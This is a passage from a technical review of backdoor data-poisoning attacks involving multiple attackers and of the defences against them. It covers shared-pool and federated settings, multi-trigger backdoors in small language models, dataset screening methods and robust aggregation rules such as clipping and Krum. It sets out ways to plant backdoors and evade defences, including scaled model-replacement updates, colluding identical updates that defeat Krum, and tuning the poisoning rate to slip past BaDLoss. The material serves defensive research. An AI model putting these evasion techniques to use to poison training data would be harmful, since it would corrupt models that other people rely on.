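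One of the indexing results is hard to believe. On MNIST with 100 attackers, clean accuracy was 68.1% without a defence and 88.5% with indexing. Each indexed model leaves out only about 0.6% of the pool, and removing so little data should not raise accuracy by 20 points.

### When attackers want the same answer

Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, repeated the game with up to 100 attackers and set the trigger's size separately from the poisoning rate. They still divided a fixed part of the pool among the attackers, so each attacker's share shrank as the number of attackers grew. Across four image datasets, the ASR was 90% to 100% with one attacker and averaged 12% to 28% with 100. The standard deviations were 14 to 22 points, so some attackers did far better than the average.

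They also found that with 100 attackers, the model gave the correct answer for images with a trigger only 10% to 16% of the time. Interference between the attackers made the model less likely to give the wrong answers they had chosen, but it didn't make the model safe. A stop sign with a sticker might no longer be classified as a speed-limit sign, but it could be classified as almost anything else. Interference therefore does little to hinder an attacker who only wants the model to make mistakes. In *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks*, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) proposed three defences meant to produce correct answers as well as a low ASR.

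The follow-up's most important results concern the choice of target. The table shows the range of ASRs for five attackers on CIFAR-10 with no defence.

| Trigger | Five attackers, different targets | Five attackers, same target |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, small | 4–36% | 30–50% |
| Random pattern, medium | 2–15% | 89–98% |
| Random pattern, large | 0–76% | 92–100% |
| Medium, designed not to overlap | 9–12% | 14–15% |

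With medium-sized random patterns, the attack failed when the attackers had different targets but was very successful when they all had the same one, with an average success rate of 99.8% for 100 attackers. Datta and Shadbolt treat a shared target as cooperation, but attackers can choose the same one without communicating. For example, two spammers who poison the same filter would both want their messages labelled "not spam".

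This is probably because the random patterns overlap, so each attacker's images help teach the model a broad rule, linking noisy pixels to the target label, that helps all of them. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since patterns designed not to overlap gained almost nothing from a shared target. But the comparison doesn't include a single attacker using such a pattern. The model also classified 55% to 60% of the images with these patterns correctly, so the patterns may just be weak triggers.

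The same-target results conflict with the 2021 paper, in which five attackers with large triggers, heavy poisoning and a shared target had success rates of 7% to 8% on CIFAR-10. A similar group reached 92% to 100% in the paper from a year later. Between the two papers, the defender's share of the pool fell from 40% to 10%, and the share of their own images that attackers poisoned fell from 90% to 55%. Neither change obviously explains the reversal. The later paper also lists each of the five attackers as poisoning 0.5% of the pool, which would be right for 100 attackers, but its formula gives 9.9% for five.

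Datta and Shadbolt conclude that defenders who expect several attackers may not need strong backdoor defences and could concentrate on other weaknesses. Their own same-target results are a good reason not to follow that advice. They also found that some defences designed for one attacker increased the average ASR of several attackers. One of these is backdoor adversarial training, in which the defender trains on triggered examples it has made itself. With medium triggers and five different targets, it raised one attacker's ASR from 9.9% to 47.5%, but it helped when the attackers shared a target, lowering their ASRs from 89–98% to 13–52%.

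### Independent attackers in federated learning

In federated learning, a new attacker usually sends its own update and doesn't reduce the amount of data the others can poison. The 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues is therefore closer to the test that is missing for the shared pool. They let the model converge, then had the attackers, each with its own target class, take part in each of the next 200 rounds without scaling up their updates. The table compares the average ASR of the eight triggers when each attacker worked alone and when all eight attacked together.

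| Dataset | Each attacker alone | All eight together |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| MNIST | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 76.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 94.3% | 0.02% |

On the first three datasets, the attackers interfered with one another only moderately, and most of the eight backdoors still worked. The eighth trigger, a vertical line one pixel wide, lowered the averages with an ASR between 27% and 49%. A defender who had tested only one attacker would have seen a slightly higher ASR than any of these averages, but would not have learned that the model could carry seven other working backdoors.

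Nguyen and colleagues conclude instead that CIFAR-10 becomes more vulnerable as attackers join, because the average ASR rises from 61% with one attacker to 77% with eight. But the 61% covers only one trigger, while the 77% is an average over eight different ones. The ASR of that first trigger fell to 32% with three attackers before recovering to 56% with eight. The 61% is also puzzling, since none of the eight triggers had an ASR below 74% in their other single-attacker runs on the same dataset.

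On Tiny-ImageNet, two attackers had attack success rates of 89% and 86%. When a third joined, the first attacker's rate was 90% and the other two fell below 5%. The first attacker's rate then dropped to 54% with five attackers and almost to zero with seven. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may be too small, or the classes too many, for so many extra tasks, but they did not test either idea. The attacks did not fail this way on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, so network size alone cannot explain the difference.

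The server included every attacker in every round, as in the repeated-poisoning tests in *DBA*. It combined only ten updates at a time, so eight attackers probably left room for only two honest clients. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 52% with one attacker to 38% with eight, a drop that an operator might notice.

Limiting the size of each update hardly affected the eight backdoors. Adding random noise to the updates lowered the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 77% to 56%, but it cut clean accuracy from 76% to 42%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test filters that try to remove malicious updates, so we can't tell from their results whether several independent attackers make such filters fail.

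Attackers who took turns did much worse. In another experiment, each of the eight multiplied its update by 100 and submitted it once, ten rounds after the previous attacker. Each backdoor reached an ASR of nearly 100% in its own round but had almost disappeared by the time the next attacker arrived. Later attackers may have overwritten earlier backdoors, but that can't be the full explanation, because most backdoors also faded when a single attacker submitted once and only honest clients followed. On Tiny-ImageNet, the last of the eight still had an ASR of 99% at the end, but the model was broken, with a clean accuracy of 0.5%.

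### Why one attacker may shut out the others

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, looked for the cause of this exclusion. They placed three independent attackers among 100 clients, each with its own target class. The server picked ten clients at random in each round, and the attacks lasted 100 rounds. With four existing attack methods and no defence, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was between 31% and 53%, but the gap between the most and least successful attackers was 80 to 93 points.

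The averages are therefore misleading. With the simplest method, the three attackers averaged 32%, but at least one exceeded 90%, so the other two must have been close to zero. Infighting determined which attacker succeeded, but a defender who saw only the average might conclude that it had made the model fairly safe.

Li and colleagues explain this through the features that the network computes before it chooses a label. An ordinary backdoor tends to give triggered images features unlike those of any normal class. Attackers who use the same method, such as relying on neurons that honest training seldom changes, can give their triggered images similar features even though their triggers look different. They then need the same neurons to produce different labels, and the attacker with the most influence over those neurons wins.

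Li and colleagues' maps of the network's features support this account, since images with different attackers' triggers lie close together. A fifth existing method, A3FL, avoids exclusion by keeping the attackers' features apart, and all three attackers averaged 99.5% with it. Li and colleagues' own method also avoids exclusion. It makes the network process triggered images much like genuine images of the target class, so the attackers no longer compete for the same unusual features. It also averaged 99.5%, and stayed above 98% as the number of attackers grew from one to five. The attackers needed no contact with one another. Against the six defences in the study, the method still averaged 92% to 97% on CIFAR-10.

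This evidence is stronger than the evidence for dilution, because changing the features also changed the outcome. It isn't conclusive, because both successful methods adjust the trigger to the model during training, which could strengthen a backdoor for other reasons. Timing may also have contributed. With ten clients drawn from 100 each round, two or more of the three attackers would be selected together in only about 2.6% of rounds, so they mostly overwrote one another in turn. Nguyen and colleagues' attackers all took part in every round, and their simple triggers coexisted on three datasets.

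### Several triggers in one language model

The clearest case of coexistence comes from language models. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They used names such as "James Bond" and "Martin King" as triggers and changed the labels of the examples that contained them. Each trigger had 150 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 3%, whether it was alone or one of three, so three triggers came with 450 poisoned examples.

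The triggers barely affected one another. In the Llama model, "James Bond" had an attack success rate of 89.5% alone and 88.2% with the other two, while "Martin King" stayed at about 90%. No trigger in any of the three models lost more than 1.3 percentage points. A name that had never served as a trigger produced the attacker's answer about 20% of the time, because the models made that many mistakes anyway. The backdoors therefore added roughly 70 points.

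Similar triggers even strengthened one another. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers, which they chose by how close the words were in the model's internal representation. The word "James" alone had an ASR of 43% when "James Bond" was the only trigger or when the other triggers were more distant, but 71% when they were close, such as "Jim Bar". When 20 other words separated "James" from "Bond", the ASR was 86% with the close triggers instead of 44%. Extra poisoned data cannot explain the difference between close and distant triggers, because both groups had it.

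All of these triggers belonged to one attacker, and the model learned them in the same training run. Each trigger reversed the correct label, so none contradicted another. The experiment shows that a language model can hold several backdoors, but not what happens when rival attackers want different answers from similar phrases. Researchers have also planted as many as ten triggers in a single image classifier.

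### Reconciling the results

Whether similar triggers help or hurt attackers may depend on whether the attackers share a target. If they do, overlapping patterns or related words teach the model the same rule, and each attacker benefits from the others' poisoned data. If they don't, the overlap teaches the model conflicting rules, and at most one attacker may succeed. This would explain the same-target results in the shared pool, the exclusion in federated learning and the mutual support among names in language models. It remains an inference because no experiment has varied both similarity and targets in all three settings.

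A test with one attacker is therefore not a reliable worst case. It probably does represent the worst case when attackers split a fixed amount of data and have different targets. But it can badly underestimate the danger when each attacker brings its own data, when several choose the same target, or when their triggers occupy separate parts of the model. Even when interference between attackers lowers their average success rate, one of them may still succeed completely.

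| Condition | Attackers weaken one another | Attackers coexist or help one another | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or additive budget | Fixed pool: five attackers fall to 5–13% on MNIST (Datta and colleagues) | Additive: eight attackers lose 9 to 15 points on three of four datasets (Nguyen and colleagues); three name triggers lose at most 1.3 (Sivapiromrat and colleagues) | Inferred. None of these studies changed only the budget. |
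| Same or different targets | Different: 2–15% with medium random patterns (Datta and Shadbolt) | Same: 89–98% with the same patterns | Tested in a shared image pool, although the 2021 results with heavy poisoning conflict. Not tested in the federated or language-model experiments. |
| Joint or sequential training | Sequential: each backdoor almost disappears before the next attacker's turn (Nguyen and colleagues) | Joint: most of the eight backdoors survive on three datasets | Inferred. The sequential attackers also submitted only once and scaled up their updates. |
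| Type of trigger | Similar internal features with different targets: usually one winner (Li and colleagues) | Separate features: all three attackers succeed. Similar names with the same aim: stronger backdoors (Sivapiromrat and colleagues) | Partly tested. Separating the features ended the exclusion, but the methods that did so may also strengthen triggers in other ways. The comparison of close and distant names was direct. |

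## Screening contributed training data

Several backdoors can coexist in one model, so a buyer who screens a dataset has to find every attacker's examples, including the less conspicuous ones. Most screening methods train a model on the suspect data, flag the examples it processes unusually, and retrain without them. Their designers usually assumed one attacker and relied on some regularity in that attacker's examples that a second attacker may break.

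### Activation clustering

A backdoored network classifies both a stop sign relabelled "speed limit" and a genuine speed-limit sign as speed limits, but for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference to separate them. The buyer trains a classifier on the whole dataset, runs every training example through it, and records the activations (neuron outputs) in the last hidden layer. The method compresses each example's activations to ten numbers, then splits each class in two with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of compact clusters.

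K-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the buyer still has to decide whether either of them is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30 in their experiments, while a class with 15% poison usually split 15/85.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. They suggest treating a class as poisoned above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15.
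- **Retraining.** The buyer trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. If it mostly gives them some other label, they are probably poison.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, Chen and colleagues' activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of examples into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Poisoned images of each digit were labelled as the next digit, so the method worked with all ten classes poisoned at once, though each class contained only one attack.

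The method assumes one suspicious cluster per class. If two attackers both target the "speed limit" class, it contains three groups, and a two-way split may group one attacker's images with the genuine ones. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this when they poisoned the warning-sign class with both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and the clustering separated the poison perfectly. However, they describe only one trigger for traffic signs, a patch like a Post-it note, so the result is weak evidence of how the method handles two attackers with different triggers.

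A buyer could easily overlook a cluster that the method has found. The poisoned class had a silhouette score of 0.09, the same as when it was clean, and its smaller cluster held 29% of the images, a similar share to that in some clean classes. Only retraining, the slowest of the three tests, exposed the poison.

Other work found problems even with a single backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean images too close together to separate. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined backdoors that arise without an attacker and found that silhouette scores for clean and backdoored sets overlapped. Many clean sets had some of the highest scores, so a buyer using the score would have raised false alarms.

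### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train on the suspect data and look inside the network, but they give each example a score instead of sorting examples into clusters. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of numbers that a late layer produces for example $x_i$, and $\bar{R}$ the average list for its class. The method finds the direction $v$ in which the class varies most, called the top singular vector, and measures how far each example lies along it:

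$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The buyer sets $\varepsilon$, an upper limit on the poisoned share of a class, removes the highest-scoring $1.5\varepsilon$ of that class's examples, and retrains from scratch.

Tran and colleagues prove that this kind of scoring separates nearly all the poison if the average clean example and the average poisoned example are far enough apart:

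$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the actual poisoned share, and $\sigma$ limits how much either group varies in any direction. The condition requires the averages to be about 11$\sigma$ apart with 5% poison, and about 24$\sigma$ apart with 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to minimise the constant. Still, it shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

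Each CIFAR-10 experiment used a single backdoor, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to the 5,000 in the target class. The procedure usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate after retraining was only 2%. The procedure also worked when cats and dogs were merged into one class, which made the clean images more varied.

This method assumes that poison creates one dominant direction in a class. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network describes each image with two numbers. A class has 900 honest images centred on (0, 0), 60 from attacker A centred on (10, 0) and 40 from attacker B centred on (0, 10), and each group varies by about one unit in every direction. The direction of greatest variation then points almost directly towards A's images. A typical image from A scores 88, while a typical image from B scores 3.4, which is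 lower than about 95 of the honest images. Even with $\varepsilon$ set correctly at 10%, the buyer would remove 150 images, including all of A's but fewer than half of B's.

Running the procedure again would probably expose B, because A's images would no longer dominate the variation. But every round also throws out clean images, and the buyer doesn't know how many rounds to run.

Later defences still assume that poison creates a dominant outlier direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, describes poison this way and uses a similar score, but does not square it, and flags examples that score well above the average. If two attackers' examples lay on opposite sides of the honest data, their scores would have opposite signs, and this rule would flag only one attacker's examples.

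### Anti-backdoor learning

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, studied how quickly the network learns each example. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. When they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, the loss always fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data).

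Their method trains for 100 epochs. For the first 20, it widens the gap with a modified loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell\,\big], \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

Whenever the loss $\ell$ on an example drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Most clean examples stay near that level, while poisoned ones, which the network learns very quickly, slip below it. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, it trains normally on everything else and raises the loss on the isolated set, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and target:

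$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{late}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell]$$

Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, tested one at a time, the method cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 7.7% and slightly raised clean accuracy. It doesn't need to find every poisoned image. It isolated 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used them to unlearn a backdoor planted with 5,000. It still lowered the ASR considerably when half the dataset was poisoned, but when 70% was poisoned, two of the four triggers kept an ASR above 60%.

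Isolating so few examples is a weakness when the network learns A's poison faster than B's. A's images may then fill all 500 places, and unlearning them does nothing to B's trigger. The method also assumes that the network always learns poison fast, which may not hold even with a single attacker. Li and colleagues found that the loss falls more slowly at lower poisoning rates, so poisoned examples may be harder to isolate when an attacker uses only a few.

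### BaDLoss

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, designed BaDLoss for several attackers. It also tracks the loss, but it makes no assumption about whether poison is learned quickly or slowly. The buyer supplies 250 examples known to be clean and mixes them into the training set. The network trains for 30 epochs, and the buyer records the loss on every example after each one. This gives each example a loss trajectory $s_i$, a list of up to 30 numbers. The buyer compares it with $N_{50}(i)$, the 50 most similar trajectories among the trusted examples:

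$$\text{score}(x_i) = \sum_{g \in N_{50}(i)} \lVert s_i - g \rVert$$

BaDLoss discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. The tracking run adds about 30% to the compute needed for ordinary training. Activation clustering and spectral signatures roughly double the compute, since they need a complete training run before the final one.

Comparing the whole loss trajectory matters because some poison does not fit either pattern. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in the peer-reviewed version of *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* that one attack's images had a higher loss than clean ones until about epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. The comparison can also catch poison from several attackers at once, because each attacker's examples can differ from the trusted ones in a different way. They do not all have to lie along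 one direction or rank among the few lowest examples.

### Seven attacks at once

In the 2024 preprint, Alex and colleagues combined seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The triggers were a four-pixel checkerboard patch; a single pixel; random noise; a pattern of dimples; wavy stripes, which did not require false labels; a change to the image's frequencies; and Narcissus, a computer-optimised pattern that needed only 25 poisoned images. They used the same attacks, except Narcissus, on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. Every attack had its own target class and kept its full poisoning rate, and no image carried two triggers. Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB.

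With no defence, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 81% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on GTSRB, while clean accuracy barely changed. The table compares the average for attacks tested one at a time with the average when all were present.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, one at a time | CIFAR-10, all seven | GTSRB, one at a time | GTSRB, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
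| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| Frequency analysis | 9.9% | 28.5% | 61.2% | 73.9% |
| Anti-backdoor learning (altered) | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| Cognitive distillation | 50.5% | 67.2% | 69.7% | 81.7% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

Alex and colleagues report that simultaneous attacks had an average success rate of 64% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on GTSRB against other defences, compared with 8% and 10% against BaDLoss. The averages for other defences include the undefended model. Without it, they are 62% and 83%, which hardly changes the comparison. Frequency analysis's apparently good result on CIFAR-10 is misleading, because the method discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to 9.8%, no better than guessing.

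The other six defences were already unreliable against single attacks, with averages of 48% and 49%, so the presence of several attackers does not explain all the results in the simultaneous columns. The clearest evidence that additional attacks matter comes from the checkerboard patch on GTSRB. Five of the six defences kept its ASR below 2% when it was the only attack, but with the others present its ASR was between 92% and 95% under all five.

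The single pixel's ASR changed even more on GTSRB, rising from 1% when it was used alone with no defence to 93% alongside the other five attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch, which sits in the same corner, made the network more sensitive to that part of the image. This is plausible, but they did not test the two triggers as a pair, and on CIFAR-10 the single pixel's ASR fell from 67% to 35% when other attacks were present. A buyer who had tested each attack separately on GTSRB would have concluded that the single pixel was harmless.

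The experiments do not establish why the older defences failed. In an appendix to the 2025 version, Alex and colleagues explain that activation clustering and spectral signatures break down when several attackers poison the same class. But in the 2024 experiments, every attack had a different target, so no class contained poison from two attackers. The 2025 version allows shared targets, but its averages for BaDLoss on both datasets are identical to those from 2024, so the attacks were probably the same. Attackers who share a class may well be harder to screen out, but this still needs to be tested separately.

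One defence, anti-backdoor learning, worked better on CIFAR-10 against several attackers than against one. The attack success rate (ASR) of Narcissus fell from 82% alone to 5% alongside other attacks, and that of the frequency trigger fell from 99% to 15%. The tables do not show how much results varied between repeated runs, so small differences in them mean little.

### Discarded data and default settings

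BaDLoss keeps ASR low but discards a lot of honest data. It removes 40% of CIFAR-10, or 20,000 images, of which at most about 4,000 were poisoned in the seven-attack test. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.1% to 94.8% on GTSRB. The drop was larger in the single-attack runs on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy averaged 85.1% instead of 91.9%. Rare classes may be affected most, because their trajectories are less stable and more likely to look suspicious.

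Some attacks also got past BaDLoss in the simultaneous tests, where the stripes kept an ASR of 34% on CIFAR-10 and the frequency trigger kept 49% on GTSRB. BaDLoss did worse on GTSRB against attacks tested one at a time, with an average ASR of 33% and an ASR of 67% for random noise, while Neural Cleanse did much better. Alex and colleagues don't explain this reversal, which makes BaDLoss a poor choice for a buyer who cares only about the worst case with one attacker.

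The settings also favoured BaDLoss. Spectral signatures, cognitive distillation and the altered anti-backdoor learning each removed 15% of the data, while BaDLoss removed 40%. Nobody reports how the other three would have done if they had also removed 40%. The 2025 version justifies 40% by showing how ASR and accuracy changed with the threshold in the CIFAR-10 test with all seven attacks, so BaDLoss's good result on that test is partly due to tuning. The GTSRB results are fairer evidence because Alex and colleagues kept the settings from CIFAR-10.

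A removal limit of 15% per class was probably too low for spectral signatures on GTSRB. With 43 classes, an average class holds about 2.3% of the images, so if an attacker poisons 1% of the dataset and relabels those images as an average-sized target class, they would make up roughly 30% of that class. Removing 15% of the class would leave at least half the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, where each class holds 10% of the data, the same attack would poison about 9% of the target class. A buyer should therefore work out the possible poisoned share for each class.

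The test of anti-backdoor learning was the least representative. Alex and colleagues found its unlearning step unstable, so they removed the suspicious examples and retrained instead. Most of their attacks on CIFAR-10 also used a poisoning rate of about 1%, whereas Li and colleagues used 10% in their main experiments. Either difference could help explain why Alex and colleagues measured an average ASR of 81% against single attacks, while Li and colleagues measured 8%.

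The 2025 version adds two defences and two datasets. The average attack success rate (ASR) for other defences against simultaneous attacks is now 63% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on GTSRB. On Imagenette, which has about 9,500 photographs, the average ASR was 19% for BaDLoss and 42% for the others. On ImageNet-1k, which has 1.2 million images, BaDLoss cut the average from 89% to 16%. Attackers had poisoned about 3,400 of those images (0.28%), and BaDLoss discarded about 480,000 to remove them.

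### Adaptive attackers

Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker could not easily evade activation clustering, because the poisoned examples would need activations like those of the target class and the attacker does not control the training that produces them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that the network represented much like ordinary images of the target class, and tested them against another defence, spectral signatures. The defence was given the class to search, and its default threshold flagged 135 images in each test, more than the 100 that were poisoned. In most tests, none of the flagged images were poisoned.

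None of the seven attacks in the simultaneous tests was designed to evade BaDLoss. An adaptive attacker would try to make poisoned examples follow the loss trajectories of clean ones. Alex and colleagues describe, but did not test, a way to do this by optimising the trigger through repeated training runs. They think it would take too much computation to be practical.

Attackers may be able to evade screening more easily by adjusting the poisoning rate. Alex and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 images with the random-noise trigger are harder to learn than clean images at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high one. At some rate in between, the two should be fairly similar in difficulty. An attacker could search for that rate on a public dataset with an ordinary model, without optimising anything. Other attackers would complicate the search, since each can change how quickly the network learns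 the rest of the data, but a defender should not rely on that for protection.

The 250 trusted examples are another possible weakness. If a supplier slipped poisoned images into them, similar poison would look normal. A buyer with no trusted data, as in the harder setting described earlier, cannot use BaDLoss.

### Text and code

Screening has also had some success outside images. Chen and colleagues added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, and activation clustering separated the poisoned reviews perfectly. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to models that process program code. All the attacks it examines could reach an attack success rate of 100%, even with a poisoning rate of 1%.

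These methods group examples by label before looking for outliers, which works for tasks such as classifying reviews as positive or negative. Text for training a general language model has no such labels, and the poisoned share can be tiny. The largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used had only 250 poisoned documents. If a buyer searched that whole dataset at once, Tran and colleagues' proof would require clean and poisoned text to be about 2,500$\sigma$ apart. If all 250 documents came from one supplier of 10,000, searching that supplier's text alone would reduce the required distance to about 15$\sigma$.

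### Records to keep about each supplier

A buyer can search this way only if each example is still marked with its supplier's name. Many datasets lose this information when files are merged, so the buyer should add the name to each example on delivery.

| What to record | How it helps |
|---|---|
| The supplier of each example, and where the supplier got it | The buyer can screen each source separately, or retrain without it. |
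| Who owns or controls the supplier | Two suppliers with one owner may be a single attacker with a larger budget. |
| The number of examples per class, with the labels as delivered and after any correction | The buyer can estimate how much of each class one supplier, or several together, could poison. |
| The delivery date and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does | The buyer can tell whether a later copy differs from the one it screened. |
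| The screening method, its settings, every example's score and what the buyer removed | The buyer can see whether removals concentrate in one supplier's data, and screen again when a better method appears. |
| Who collected and checked the trusted examples | The buyer can make sure that no supplier under suspicion provided them. |

When a buyer compares suppliers, one supplier's photographs may form a separate cluster just because it used a different camera, so someone should check the flagged examples before accusing anyone. An attacker can also spread poison across several suppliers, or publish it on many websites, so that each source contains very little. The buyer should therefore screen the combined dataset as well as each supplier's part. It should also keep the discarded examples, because a second attacker's poison may become recognisable only after the first attacker's is removed.

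## Filtering and limiting client updates during federated training

In federated learning, the server receives client updates but not the training data, so it cannot screen the data. It can instead limit how much each update counts or discard updates that look wrong. Most rules for doing this assume that honest clients outnumber malicious ones.

In the formulas below, $\Delta_i$ is the update from client $i$, $n$ is the number of updates in the round, and $f$ is the number of malicious updates that the operator configures the rule to tolerate. The formulas weight all clients equally, as many experiments do, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating how many examples it holds.

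### Model replacement and clipping

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* gave the name model replacement to the scaled-up attack described earlier. An attacker who has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants the server to adopt it submits

$$\Delta_{\text{attack}} = n\,(X - w_t)$$

The server divides this by $n$ when it averages, so the new model is $X$ plus one $n$th of the sum of the honest updates. Late in training the honest updates nearly cancel out, so the new model is almost exactly $X$.

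With ten clients, the attacker's update has to be ten times as long as the change it wants. Fang and Chen (2023) note in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* that this makes it stand out from the others and easy to stop. Norm clipping does so by setting a maximum length $S$ and shrinking any update that exceeds it:

$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

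If the server clips ten equally weighted updates to length 1, each client can move the average by at most 0.1. Four attackers pushing in the same direction can move it by 0.4, because clipping doesn't limit the combined effect of several clients, even when one person controls them all.

If six honest clients, who do not coordinate, send updates of length 1 in unrelated directions, their combined contribution has length $\sqrt{6}/10$, or about 0.24, which is less than the four attackers' 0.4. A single attacker among nine such honest clients contributes 0.1, compared with their 0.3. The attackers' contributions can also add up over many rounds, although honest training will undo some of them.

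Many servers add random noise after clipping, to drown out whatever push remains:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i' + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Noise that is just large enough to hide a push of 0.1 must be four times larger to hide a push of 0.4. But more noise damages the model, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' test with eight independent attackers.

Attackers can also avoid scaling. Fang and Chen's attack flips the signs of the 1% or so of parameters that matter least to the ordinary task, then trains the model as usual.

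### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server lines up the $n$ proposed changes to a parameter, takes the middle one, and repeats this for every parameter in the model. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values and averages the rest:

$$\text{TM}_p = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{k=f+1}^{n-f} \Delta_{(k),p}$$

Here $\Delta_{(k),p}$ is the $k$th smallest proposed change to parameter $p$.

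Suppose nine honest clients propose changes of −0.4, −0.3 and so on up to 0.4, so that the median is 0. If an attacker joins and proposes either 1 or 1,000, the median moves to 0.05. Four such attackers move it to 0.2. The trimmed mean fails more abruptly, because if the server drops only two values at each end, two of the four attackers' values stay in the average, and the attackers can make them as large as they like.

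Attackers can shift every parameter at once, so shifts as small as 0.2 per parameter can add up to a large change in the model. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Hammer and Anvil* about the median of means, which averages random groups of updates and takes the median of the group averages. The argument applies to the plain median too.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum does not average at all. It picks a single update and discards the rest. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) set out the rule in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. Each update gets a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

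$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2, \qquad |N(i)| = n-f-2$$

Krum uses the update with the lowest score as the update for the whole round. Multi-Krum repeats the selection several times, removing the selected update from the pool each time, and averages the selected updates.

The limit on $f$ given earlier, $n \ge 2f+3$, applies to both rules. It ensures that each malicious update's score includes at least two distances to honest updates, even if all $f$ malicious updates are identical.

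Identical copies do help the attackers, though, because the distance between two copies is zero. Suppose there are ten clients and $f = 3$, so each score covers five neighbours. The honest updates all lie at distance 1 from one another, and the malicious clients send identical updates that are equally far from every honest update. The table shows how large that distance can be while the malicious updates still beat the honest scores.

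| Identical malicious updates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance below which Krum selects one | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 1.58 | No limit |

Three attackers are within the limit the operator set, but they can already send a wider range of updates than one attacker can, and five can send any update at all. Real updates are less evenly spaced, so the exact figures will differ, but the range still widens in the same way for a group of attackers.

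A malicious update also does more harm if Krum selects it than if it is averaged with others, because it then has all of the weight instead of, say, a tenth in an average of ten. Multi-Krum reduces this problem by averaging several selected updates, but with either rule the sample of clients can still, by chance, contain more than $f$ attackers.

### FLAME, FoolsGold and FLTrust

FLAME combines several of these ideas. It compares the directions of the clients' contributions, using the cosine of the angle between each pair, and groups similar ones with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that works out the number of groups for itself. It discards everything outside the largest group. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length and adds noise:

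$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\operatorname{median}_j \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

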